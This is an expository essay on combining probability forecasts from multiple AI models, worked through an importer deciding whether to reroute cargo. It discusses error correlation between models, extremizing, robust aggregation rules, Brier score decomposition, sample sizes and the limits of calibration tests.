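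With several models, one can measure what each adds by removing it and seeing how much lower the best team of the remaining models scores. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* with five models on 113 questions, using a scale on which a forecast of 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but the best team scored about 1.7 points lower without it. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the best team's score by less than 0.1 points, since each could largely replace the other. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few questions.

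An identity that Aitchison and colleagues cite explains why a less accurate model can be more useful:

error of the average = average error − average squared distance from the average

In the earlier example, averaging 20% and 70% improved the Brier score by 0.0625, which is the square of each forecast's 0.25 distance from the average. Disagreement alone is not enough, because a model that answered at random would also disagree with the others, and it could raise the average error by more than its disagreement offset.

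These tests of averages also don't measure part of what agreement can add, because two forecasts of 70% average to 70% whether or not the models are independent.

### Pushing an average outwards

Forecasters stay close to their starting point partly because there is evidence they haven't seen. Averaging their forecasts keeps all of that caution, even if each forecaster has seen evidence the others haven't. *Extremizing* corrects for this by moving the average further towards 0% or 100%.

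*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives an example in which someone picks a coin at random from a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed coin, then tosses it. A forecaster who sees it land heads should give a probability of 2/3 that it has two heads. If two forecasters saw the same toss, the combined probability is still 2/3. If they saw different tosses of the same coin, and both landed heads, it is 4/5. Both forecasters say 2/3 in either case, so their forecasts alone don't determine how far to extremize.

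Their *partial-information model* generalizes this. It treats the evidence about an event as a large pool of small pieces, some positive and some negative, and the event happens if the pieces add up to more than zero. Each forecaster sees some of the pieces and calculates the probability that the total is positive. Forecasts differ only because forecasters have seen, or used, different pieces.

Suppose that N forecasters each see an equal share of the pool, and that any two have a fraction λ of their pieces in common. The best combination then multiplies the average forecast, on a scale similar to log-odds, by

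N/[1 + (N − 1)λ]

and by a further factor that grows with the amount of evidence the group has seen. The expression is the effective number of advisors, with overlap in place of correlation. If three models each see a fifth of the pool and each say 70%, the combined probability is 70% if they saw the same fifth, 80% if each pair shares half of its evidence, and 99% if there is no overlap. The last figure is higher than the 93% in the earlier table because the three models have now seen three fifths of everything that decides the outcome.

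The model assumes a starting probability of 50%, and in practice extremizing often means pushing forecasts away from 50%. This is a mistake when the base rate is different. Suppose two models with independent evidence both forecast a 35% chance of a port closure. If both started at 50%, the combined probability is 22%. If both started at the 10% base rate for port closures, each model's evidence favors a closure, and the combined probability is 72%. Pushing away from 50% would keep the cargo on its present route when it should be rerouted.

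### Rules for unknown dependence

Often nobody knows how much evidence two models share. One response is to combine their forecasts using the rule that does best in the worst case. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2017) compares each rule with an imagined observer who has all the forecasters' evidence and knows how it was generated. A rule's *regret* is the expected squared difference between its answer and that observer's.

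If the forecasters' evidence can fit together in any way, no rule for combining their forecasts has a lower worst-case regret than always answering 50%, which has a worst-case regret of 0.25. The worst case is like the earlier example of two people who each saw one coin toss, where no formula can be used to work out from their two forecasts of 50% whether the tosses match.

Much better guarantees are possible if one forecaster knows everything the other knows and more, even if the listener can't tell which one it is. A plain average then has a worst-case regret of 0.0625, and following whichever forecast is further from 50% can have a regret of at least 0.071. Arieli and colleagues prove that the lowest possible worst-case regret is about 0.0225. Their rule is a weighted average that gives more weight to forecasts close to 0% or 100%. A forecast x has a weight proportional to 1/[x(1 − x)],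 or to the square root of this if the forecasts are more than 40 points apart. For forecasts of 20% and 70%, the rule gives 43%. According to *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026), the same guarantee holds for a quantity whose possible values the listener doesn't know. An importer who knows which model is better informed can adopt that model's forecast.

Arieli and his co-authors also consider two forecasters who are independent given the outcome, when the listener doesn't know their starting probability. The listener can guess that it was the average of the two forecasts and then apply Bayes' theorem, with a worst-case regret of 0.026. Under this rule, two models that say 70% leave the listener at 70%. As with the importer and the advisor, the same two forecasts can justify a higher or a lower answer depending on the starting probability.

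Consulting more models doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the importer consults 1,000 independent models, and 750 give a 75% chance of closure while 250 give 25%. If half of all disputes close a port, this split could be the usual pattern before a closure. If 70% do, nearly all the models would give 75% before a closure, so the same split could be the pattern when the port stays open. Arieli and colleagues prove that as the number of such forecasters grows, the worst-case regret of every rule approaches 0.25 again. Looking up the base rate would help the importer more than consulting another thousand models.

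Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, rule out cases like the matching coins by assuming diminishing returns, which roughly means that a forecaster's evidence is worth less to someone who already has the others' evidence. They grade a rule by how much it improves on the starting probability, as a share of the improvement possible with all the evidence. The table gives the share each rule guarantees.

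| Forecasters | Pick one at random | Average them | Push the average away from a known starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 76% |
| 3 | 33% | 52% | 60% |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 41% |
| 7 | 14% | 25% | 31% |

The shares fall as forecasters join because the rules are compared with a larger body of evidence. If the starting probability is unknown, no rule can guarantee much more than averaging does. If it is known, the best push multiplies the average's distance from it by a factor that approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the group grows. That factor is a compromise between complete overlap in the forecasters' evidence, which calls for no push, and full independence, which calls for a large one.

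Developers of AI forecasters have borrowed this number for a different operation. They multiply a forecast's log-odds by √3, which pushes it away from 50%, so 70% becomes 81%. In *AIA Forecaster*, this improved the Brier score of an average of ten runs from 0.1140 to 0.1076. But when Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, applied it to a forecaster built on GPT-5.1, the score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Repeated runs of one system probably share most of their evidence, so the earlier gain may have come from correcting a system that hedged too much. Anyone considering this adjustment should first check whether past forecasts were too close to 50%.

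### The importer's overlap with the models

The importer may have read the same newspapers as the models. *Combining Overlapping Information* examines opinions that depend on each other because of shared information, and finds that the effects can be surprising even in simple cases. In an earlier calculation, for example, the advisor's evidence separated the two outcomes twice as well as the importer's, and at a correlation of 0.5 the importer's evidence added nothing to the advisor's.

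The log-odds model gives the general rule. If the advisor's evidence separates the outcomes k times as well, the importer should multiply their own movement from the shared starting point by

(1 − rk)/(1 − r²)

and add it to the advisor's movement multiplied by (1 − r/k)/(1 − r²). The importer's weight reaches zero when r is 1/k. With an advisor three times as discerning, the importer's own evidence therefore stops helping at a correlation of only one third. Above that, the weight is negative, because the importer's evidence is useful only for estimating the error they share with the advisor. Few people know r well enough to attempt this, and it is safer for them to give their own evidence no weight.

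People's opinions may also come partly from AI systems they have already consulted. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions open before and after ChatGPT's release. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but no more than expected from their general movement towards the truth. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated, so some influence remains possible.

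If the importer's evidence is independent of the models', a second model's forecast can change whether the importer should reroute the cargo. Suppose the importer and both models started from even odds. The first model's 70% forecast then raises the importer's estimate from 20% to 37%, just below the 40% at which rerouting pays. A second 70% forecast would raise it to 58% if the models were independent of each other, but only to 39% if the correlation between them were 0.8. In the correlated case, an importer who treated the models as independent would spend $40,000 on rerouting to avoid an expected loss of about $39,000.

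## How alike are the errors of current AI models?

Whether two forecasts of 70% should raise the importer's probability to 58% or only to 39% depends on how closely the two models' errors are related. Researchers have measured this mostly on exam questions, which are plentiful and have known answers, and less often on forecasts of real events.

### Shared mistakes on exam questions

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to about 12,000 questions from another. For each pair of models, it measured how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. On the first leaderboard, where every question had three wrong options, the average pair chose the same one 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked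 wrong options at random. On the second, where most questions had nine wrong options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate models. According to Kim and colleagues' regression on the first leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points.

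Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are much more plausible than others. Suppose one wrong option attracts 75% of the wrong answers to each question and the other two share the rest equally. Models that err independently would then agree on 59% of their joint mistakes, almost exactly the observed figure. A majority vote of models would still fail on many of these questions, but people might choose the same wrong options. Accurate models may also agree more because the questions they still get wrong are the ones with the most plausible wrong options, or with errors in the answer key. When the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are usually counted as making the same mistake.

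Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure, CAPA, adjusts for accuracy, since two accurate models often agree just because both are right. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% of them by chance: 64% because both are right, and 1% because both pick the same wrong option. If they actually agree on 80%, their agreement is 42% of the way from chance to complete agreement, so their similarity is 0.42. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option, but its chance level is still calculated as if all wrong options were equally likely to be chosen.

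In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) accounted for tempting wrong answers by using a stricter chance baseline. For each pair among 38 models, they estimated how often the other 36 models' wrong answers to the same question coincided. Models still tended to fail together more than this baseline predicted.

They also looked for a way to predict which models will fail together. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compressed different models' responses together, as in a zip file. Texts with more patterns in common compress smaller. After removing the effect of how often each character code appears, they found that models whose responses had fewer patterns in common also shared fewer failures on ten unrelated benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum,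 joint failure fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. Differences in the meaning of the responses had almost no effect (0.141 and 0.139).

The rank correlation between this kind of difference and joint failure was −0.22, after controlling for the models' accuracy and the meaning of their responses. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the difference accounted for only about 5% of the remaining variation in rank. Tieman and Markou did not test whether teams chosen this way perform better.

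The importer can't use any of these figures to decide how far to update. Whether a port will close is a yes-or-no question, and two models that both get such a question wrong must have given the same wrong answer, so counting shared wrong answers provides no information here.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 four-option questions without internet access. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

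Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group "knows" the answer but that voting cannot recover it, because the models make the same mistakes. The 98.4% figure is weak evidence for this, since fifteen people guessing independently at random would produce at least one right answer on 98.7% of four-option questions.

The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored about ten percentage points above their average of 74.6%. The weakest model scored 57.7%. The vote would therefore have helped an importer who didn't know which model was best, though one who knew would have done better using that model alone.

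Some of the shared mistakes came from the questions. Two of the ten hardest depended on a document that the models did not receive, another depended on a recent court ruling, and one contained contradictory figures. The strongest models gave the most similar answers, whichever company made them. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. But this comparison includes correct answers, so the similarity is partly due to strong models usually being right.

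### Shared errors in forecasts

Spiro's 568 questions about real events are closer to the importer's problem. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, and about 0.75 between each of them and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models are now several generations old. As explained earlier, the measure also overstates their dependence, because the models' errors on each question all include the same unpredictable outcome.

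Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that he cites for human forecasters, and concludes that the models are three to five times as correlated. The human figures were almost certainly calculated differently. The Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.084 on his questions. Two calibrated forecasters that good would have an error correlation of at least 0.34 by his measure, even if they were independent given the outcome. Individual forecasters are usually less accurate than the community, so their correlation would be higher still. A fair comparison would calculate both correlations the same way on the same questions.

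All three models gave too much probability to "yes", by 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini, which is better evidence of a shared error. Averaging the models leaves most of this error, but anyone with a record of the models' forecasts could subtract it.

Spiro's results suggest that consulting all three models helps more than he concludes. He writes that it is only marginally more informative than consulting one, but the scores, biases and correlations he reports imply that a plain average of the three models' forecasts would have had a Brier score of about 0.150. Claude, the best of the three, scored 0.161, and the three models' scores averaged 0.175.

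### Have these errors spread to human forecasters?

If people adopt the models' errors, the importer's opinion becomes less independent of the advisor's. Spiro's test on 179 Metaculus questions found no clear evidence that people do this. The community's forecast moved an estimated 0.02 points towards the models' for each percentage point of difference between them, after allowing for its movement towards the truth (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.07).

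The test has low statistical power, and its timing weakens it further. Spiro compared the last community forecast before November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023, only two months after ChatGPT's release. He also took the models' forecasts from later systems, which nobody could have consulted at the time. We can therefore learn little from the test about people who have used AI forecasters for years.

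Spiro also compared models' and people's errors by topic. Across five topics, the two groups' average errors had a correlation of 0.87 for questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release and −0.28 for later questions. He suggests that the models learned existing human biases from their training data. But each correlation is calculated from only five points, the later one uses only 60 questions, and neither is statistically significant, so the results are consistent with his explanation but could also be due to chance.

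### When combining models helps

A group's averaged forecast nearly always beats its average member, but beating its best member is much harder. Many of the apparently conflicting results come from comparing the averaged forecast with different benchmarks.

Suppose two models have Brier scores A and B, where A is the better (lower) score, and their errors have a correlation of r. If neither has an overall bias, the score of their plain average is

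(A + B + 2r√(AB))/4

Here r should include the shared outcome, because the Brier score also compares forecasts with outcomes. The table shows how much worse the second model's score can be before combining the two models' forecasts stops improving on the first model's alone. The last column uses the best fixed weights instead of equal ones.

| Correlation of errors | Limit for a plain average | Limit with the best weights |
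|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 52% worse | 178% worse |
| 0.8 | 23% worse | 56% worse |
| 0.9 | 11% worse | 23% worse |
| 0.95 | 5% worse | 11% worse |

A much less accurate model can therefore still improve a combined forecast if its errors are different enough and its weight is small enough. If the errors are nearly identical, adding even a slightly less accurate model to a plain average makes the forecast worse.

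Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested whether two weaker models could match a stronger one. They sorted 70 models from ForecastBench into 16 overlapping groups whose members had answered the same questions, then combined the forecasts of every pair that excluded the group's best model. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the best model. But they identified the successful pairs by their scores on the test questions, and a group could contain as many as 136 pairs, so some would have looked good by luck.

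The success rate across all 1,121 pairs is a better guide for someone who must choose in advance. With weights learned from other questions, 28% of the pairs matched or beat the best model, compared with only 6% with a plain average. The learned weights did not have to sum to 1, so they could also correct forecasts that were generally too high. However, Peng and colleagues report that correcting individual models does not explain most of the gains. They split the questions at random, whereas an importer would have to learn the weights from past questions and hope they still applied.

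Using three, four or five models instead of two brought little further benefit. The gains were most common on finance questions, where the best models' Brier scores were between 0.21 and 0.25, hardly better than always forecasting 50%.

A large group can do much worse than a small one if it includes weak forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the top ten AI systems in a Metaculus tournament scored 0.26 points per question below a team of ten professional forecasters, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A team of all 274 systems scored 12.08 points below the professionals. The additional systems evidently increased the average error by more than their disagreement could offset. Someone who wanted to copy the smaller team would have to use earlier results to choose its members.

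Choosing only the most accurate systems isn't always best either. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows that for true-or-false questions this would be best if the models' errors were independent. The paper gives an example in which a mixed team with an average accuracy of 72% finds the right answer, while a team averaging 81% fails because nearly all its members are GPT models that make the same error. In the experiment by Aitchison and colleagues, the best combination of five forecasts was two from a model trained specifically for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini improved the score by at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, while adding the specially trained model improved it by about 2.7.

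### Repeated runs and discussion

Averaging several runs of one system avoids the problem of weak members, since every run is equally good on average. In *AIA Forecaster*, the mean of ten runs had a Brier score of 0.1140, compared with 0.1182 for a single run. If the runs were independent given the question, these scores imply that a run typically differed from the system's average forecast by about seven percentage points, and that even an unlimited number of runs would have improved the score only to about 0.1135.

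Repetition brought only a small gain, as it did with the small models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested. The AIA runs searched for news separately, so some found facts that others missed, whereas the small models did not search at all.

Mixing different small models helped somewhat more. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of each model. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried significantly beat a team of copies of the most accurate model. The models' errors were too similar for mixing to make up for the lower accuracy of the weaker models.

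Discussion can increase agreement without improving accuracy. When copies of the same model saw each other's answers and revised their own twice, their disagreement fell by 93%, but their shared error hardly changed. Models that revised alone improved at least as much. An importer who asks several copies to discuss the port should therefore not treat their final agreement as additional evidence.

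The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that discussion improves accuracy in groups of different models, and that giving each model separate evidence helps keep them from following one another. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not check the first result because a software bug gave many of their mixed groups incorrect versions of other models' answers.

AIA Forecaster has a supervisor, another AI agent that looks for disagreements among the ten runs, searches for facts that might settle them, and changes the average only if it is highly confident. The supervisor improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1125, most likely because it found new evidence. A supervisor that only read the existing forecasts and reasoned about them scored 0.1168, which was worse than the plain average.

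### Why do models err alike?

A shared base model is the best established cause of similar errors. Developers often build several models by further training the same original model in different ways. On the larger leaderboard studied by Kim and colleagues, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about eight percentage points more often if they had the same base architecture. A Llama model and a version of it that can also process images gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both missed. But most pairs with different architectures also agreed far more often than random choice would predict, so common ancestry explains only part of the similarity. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not detect any greater correlation within model families than between them.

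Similar training after the base model is finished may also make models' errors more alike. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that *instruction tuning*, which trains a model to follow requests, strengthens the tendency of more capable models to make similar mistakes. The specially trained model was useful in the experiment by Aitchison and colleagues, which suggests that different training can make a model's errors more distinctive. But they did not test the same model without that training, so they can't show how much of the difference it caused.

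Shared training data is the most obvious explanation for similar errors and perhaps the hardest to test. Large models learn from much of the same public internet, so they might absorb the same misconceptions and know little about the same subjects. Spiro suggests shared data, similar training methods and similar architectures as explanations, but does not separate their effects. Separating them would require training otherwise identical models on different data, which none of these studies did.

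Models can also appear to share errors when the official answers are wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that 5.5% of their questions might have this problem. Excluding those questions changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%, so mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause in their study. All 15 models also tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, much as people do when they judge magnitudes. Removing this pattern still left correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 between different models' average errors.

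For forecasts, the information that models receive may affect how alike their errors are as much as their training does. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites a finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in making this criticism. But the point is sound, because even unrelated models would agree almost perfectly if they copied the same price.

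Before treating a second forecast of 70% as support for the first, the importer can ask both systems for their sources and check whether the forecasts rest on the same market price or news report. They can also ask the second system to forecast without access to the first system's sources. This would prevent a single report from counting twice, though it would not remove errors that both models learned in training.

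## How much can a record of past forecasts prove?

The importer consults this advisor because it has the better record on such questions. A good record can also come from easy questions or from luck, so the importer needs to know how the advisor got it.

### Easy questions and good forecasts

The Brier score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. Murphy split the refinement part again in 1973, in a formula that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, use to grade AI forecasters:

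Brier score = uncertainty + calibration part − resolution

If a fraction b of all the events happened, *uncertainty* is b(1 − b). This is the score someone would get by forecasting b every time, so it depends only on the questions. *Resolution* measures how well the forecaster sorted the events. It is the squared difference between b and the fraction of events that happened in each group of identical forecasts, averaged over all the forecasts.

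Suppose the advisor has forecast 100 disputes, 20 of which closed a port. It gave a 70% chance of closure in 20 disputes, and 12 of those ended in one. It gave 10% in the other 80, and 8 of those did. Uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The 70% forecasts were ten points too high and the 10% forecasts were exactly right, so the calibration part is 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.002. Resolution is 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.04. The Brier score is therefore 0.16 + 0.002 − 0.04 = 0.122.

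A rival's much better score of 0.0475 could come from saying 5% every time, with a resolution of zero, if only 5% of the events in its record happened. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful if its resolution is larger than its calibration part, meaning it beats the base rate. The advisor meets this standard and the rival doesn't. When two forecasters answer the same questions, uncertainty is the same for both and doesn't affect the comparison.

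Small groups distort both of the other terms. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 70% only ten times, luck alone produces an average squared gap of 0.7 × 0.3/10 = 0.021 between the forecast and the observed frequency. That is about twice the squared gap of 0.01 for the advisor's 70% forecasts, so the importer can't conclude much from ten forecasts that look badly calibrated.

Even a reliably lower Brier score doesn't guarantee better decisions. Suppose two forecasters are both calibrated. The first forecasts 0% half the time and 40% the other half, while the second forecasts 10% three-quarters of the time and 50% the rest. Both average 20%. The first has the better Brier score, 0.12 against 0.13, but its forecasts never justify rerouting, which saves the importer money only above 40%. The second saves the importer an expected $10,000 whenever it forecasts 50%. Foster and Hart (2026)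 prove in *Proper Calibeating* that a forecaster who is calibrated in the long run by the Brier standard is also calibrated under every other bounded score that rewards honesty, but that the ranking of two calibrated forecasters can change with the score.

### How many questions does it take?

Suppose the advisor's true Brier score is 0.01 lower than a rival's, and the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15. Two forecasters who usually differ by 15 percentage points on questions near 50% would have roughly that standard deviation, because the one whose forecast is closer to the outcome scores about 0.15 better on each question.

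After n questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.15/√n. An observed gap of 0.01 is significant at the usual two-sided 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, which takes

(1.96 × 0.15/0.01)² ≈ 860 questions

With 860 questions, however, the observed gap will fall below 0.01 by chance about half the time, so the test has only an even chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance requires about 1,760 questions, enough to make the true gap 2.8 standard errors. Doubling the gap cuts the number needed to a quarter. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that about 350 forecasts are enough to detect an advantage of 0.02 over market prices, which matches what a one-sided test with the same standard deviation would need.

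These figures assume that both forecasters answer the same questions. *AIA Forecaster* explains that comparing them question by question can reveal a small but steady advantage that the wide error margins on their separate scores would hide. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), for example, a group of experts had a mean Brier score of 0.157 on 157 questions, with a standard error of 0.019, so their long-run score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.19. If two forecasters with scores that variable answered different questions, detecting a gap of 0.01 would take about 8,800 questions each. The experts' median score was only 0.0225, so a minority of bad misses accounted for most of the average.

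A record of forecasts on related questions is weaker evidence of an advisor's skill than a record on the same number of independent questions. A hundred questions that all depend on who wins an election provide closer to one question's worth of evidence than a hundred, for the same reason that ten similar models are worth about two independent ones.

The importer may need far fewer cases, because sharp disagreements are very informative. If the advisor says 70%, the importer says 20%, and closures follow 70% of the time, the advisor's expected advantage is 0.25 per disagreement. About 26 such disagreements give an 80% chance of detecting that advantage, but few importers have seen that many.

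### Learning reliability from a short record

A Bayesian can start with an opinion about how often the advisor's 70% forecasts come true and revise it after each outcome, without waiting for a statistically significant result. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the simplest case. If every long-run frequency between 0 and 1 seems equally likely at first, then after r successes in n trials the probability of another success is (r + 1)/(n + 2). If the advisor gave a 70% chance of closure in each of ten labour disputes and four ended in closure, the probability of closure the next time the advisor says 70% is 5/12, or 42%.

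But the importer knows more than that about forecasters. Suppose that in some *reference class*, a set of similar cases, a fraction m of the 70% forecasts came true. The importer can treat this as if it were k extra observations:

estimate = (km + r)/(k + n)

The estimate starts at m and moves towards the record as n grows, which statisticians call *shrinkage*. k depends on how much reliability varies within the class. With m at 70%, a k of 20 is right if the true frequency for different topics typically lies about ten points from 70%. If it typically lies only five points away, k is about 80 and the ten disputes barely change the estimate.

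The importer also has to choose the class. The table shows the estimate for three invented classes, using the same ten disputes and a k of 20.

| Reference class | How often its 70% forecasts came true | Estimate for the next dispute |
|---|---|---|
| All of this advisor's forecasts | 70% | 60% |
| AI forecasts about labour disputes | 50% | 47% |
| Anybody's forecasts about port closures | 35% | 37% |

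The importer would reroute in the first two cases but not in the third. The forecasts in a narrow class resemble the present case more closely, but there are fewer of them, and no formula determines the best compromise. A sensible importer would check whether using a different class changes the decision, and look for more data if it does.

### Why the best of many looks better than it is

People often choose an advisor from the top of a leaderboard. Suppose 50 equally good forecasters each answer 150 questions, and luck gives each one's average score a standard deviation of 0.15/√150, or about 0.012. If their luck is independent, the leader will typically look about 0.028 better than it is.

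Suppose instead that their true scores have a standard deviation of 0.01. Skill then accounts for 40% of the variance in the observed scores. The leader will typically be about 0.036 ahead of the average, but its expected lead on new questions is only 40% of that, or 0.014. This is shrinkage again, with the other forecasters as the reference class. An importer can avoid the calculation by choosing the leader on one set of questions and judging it on another.

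Leaderboards can also reward gambling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical benchmark about US politics in which many answers depend on who wins an evenly balanced presidential election. A system that picks a winner and answers every question accordingly has a 50% chance of an excellent score, which gives it a much better chance of coming first than a calibrated system. A developer who entered two such systems, one for each candidate, would be certain to have one with an excellent score to advertise.

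### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

So far the importer has worried about luck, but a series of theorems shows that some tests fail to identify knowledge even with unlimited data.

Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. A weather forecaster of this kind must also be certain of being calibrated on any infinite subset of days chosen by a rule that uses only information available beforehand, such as the days after rain. The theorem holds even if the forecaster's beliefs about the weather are absurd, so an advisor's confidence in its own calibration is no evidence that it is calibrated.

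Dawid considered this a serious problem for the theory of coherence, because a coherent forecaster can't learn from the record that they are miscalibrated, however strong the evidence. The importer doesn't have this problem, because lowering someone else's 70% to 60% after seeing their record is ordinary learning.

Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) proves that a forecaster who knows nothing can still guarantee calibration. The forecaster has to randomise, because an opponent who could predict the forecasts and control the weather would make it rain whenever the forecast chance of rain was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so that every forecast was wrong by at least 50 points.

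Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof that randomising solves this. Suppose the opponent chooses the weather by some method, perhaps with dice, and reveals the method but not the rolls. The forecaster can then work out the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest percentage point. Over a long period these forecasts will be calibrated, apart from small errors due to rounding and luck. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that if both sides can randomise, it makes no difference which of them reveals their method first. So there must be one randomised forecasting method that does equally well against every opponent, including one who knows the method. To use it, the forecaster needs no information about the weather except what has already happened.

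A tester might also require calibration on even-numbered days, or on days that follow two dry ones. Foster and Vohra report that an ignorant forecaster can pass all such checks at once, even if they cover every rule a computer could use to select days.

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result to almost any pass-or-fail test that ends after a fixed number of forecasts. If someone who states the true probabilities would pass at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are, then an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can also pass at least 95% of the time, whatever happens. The proof again uses a minimax theorem. If an opponent chooses at random among several ways of generating the weather, that random choice is itself a way of generating the weather, and a forecaster who knew it would pass by stating the true probabilities.

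The theorem doesn't rule out every test. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that there are tests an ignorant forecaster can't pass, but they have to use predictions that depend on data not yet available. For example, a tester might ask today what the forecaster would say next week if it rained until then. Shmaya proved that, within an extremely broad class, any test that uses only the actual forecasts and outcomes can be manipulated. An importer could put hypothetical questions to an AI system more easily than to a human expert, though Foster and Vohra warn that exposing an ignorant forecaster this way may take an extremely long time.

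The tester also benefits if the forecaster has limited computing power. Foster and Vohra describe a quick test, due to Fortnow and Vohra, in which the sequence of outcomes can encode a large number followed by its factors. A forecaster who doesn't know how the outcomes are generated would have to factor large numbers efficiently to pass, which most experts think an ordinary computer can't do.

These results matter less for the Brier score, because calibration alone doesn't guarantee a low score. Foster and Hart therefore recommend testing experts by that score instead. But if each day has an independent 50% chance of rain, nobody can score below 0.25 in the long run. A tester has to know how predictable the weather is to set a pass mark or to judge whether 0.122 is a good score.

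### Comparing one forecaster with another

A tester with two forecasters can check them against each other. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes *cross-calibration*, which groups cases by both forecasts. Suppose one economist repeatedly gives a 40% chance that unemployment will rise when another gives 30%. Unemployment can't rise in both 40% and 30% of those periods, so at least one economist must fail the test if the disagreement continues.

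A forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the other forecaster does. When such a forecaster is present, a forecaster who doesn't know them will fail unless the true probabilities belong to a set that is small in a topological sense. If neither knows them, a stricter version of the test will almost never pass both, but it also fails some forecasters who do know the true probabilities.

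The importer can use their own past forecasts as the second set. Cross-calibration then becomes the earlier test of whether events the advisor put at 70% happen about 70% of the time, even when the importer had put them at 20%. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Strähl and Ziegel, 2015) provides statistical tests for this and applies them to the Bank of England's inflation forecasts.

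*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one with any desired reliability in a fixed time. The test compares the probabilities each expert gave to what actually happened. Suppose that in every dispute the advisor puts the chance of a closure at 70% and the importer puts it at 20%. Each closure then multiplies the odds in the advisor's favour by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, and each dispute without a closure multiplies them by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. After ten disputes with seven closures, the odds are about 340 times what they were at the start.

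That factor measures only which of the two did better. If the true rate were 50%, the advisor would still win in the long run, even though its forecasts were 20 points too high. Foster and Vohra also cite Olszewski and Sandroni's result that when no forecaster knows the truth, all of them can produce false forecasts that pass a comparative test designed to find one who does. Comparison therefore helps most when there is some reason to think one of the candidates is good.

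### Weighting advisors by their past errors

A principal with several advisors can avoid deciding which of them is an expert. Vovk and Zhdanov (2007), in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, study a method that starts with equal weights and reduces an advisor's weight after each error. On a yes-or-no question, the principal multiplies each weight by

e^(−2 × Brier score on that question)

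and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose the importer treats their own 20% and the advisor's 70% as two sources of advice. If the port closes, the factors are e^(−1.28) = 0.28 and e^(−0.18) = 0.84, so equal weights become 25% and 75%. The combined forecast is close to a weighted average but not identical. With equal weights it is 46% instead of 45%.

With K advisors, the method guarantees that after any number of questions

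total Brier score ≤ best advisor's total + (ln K)/2

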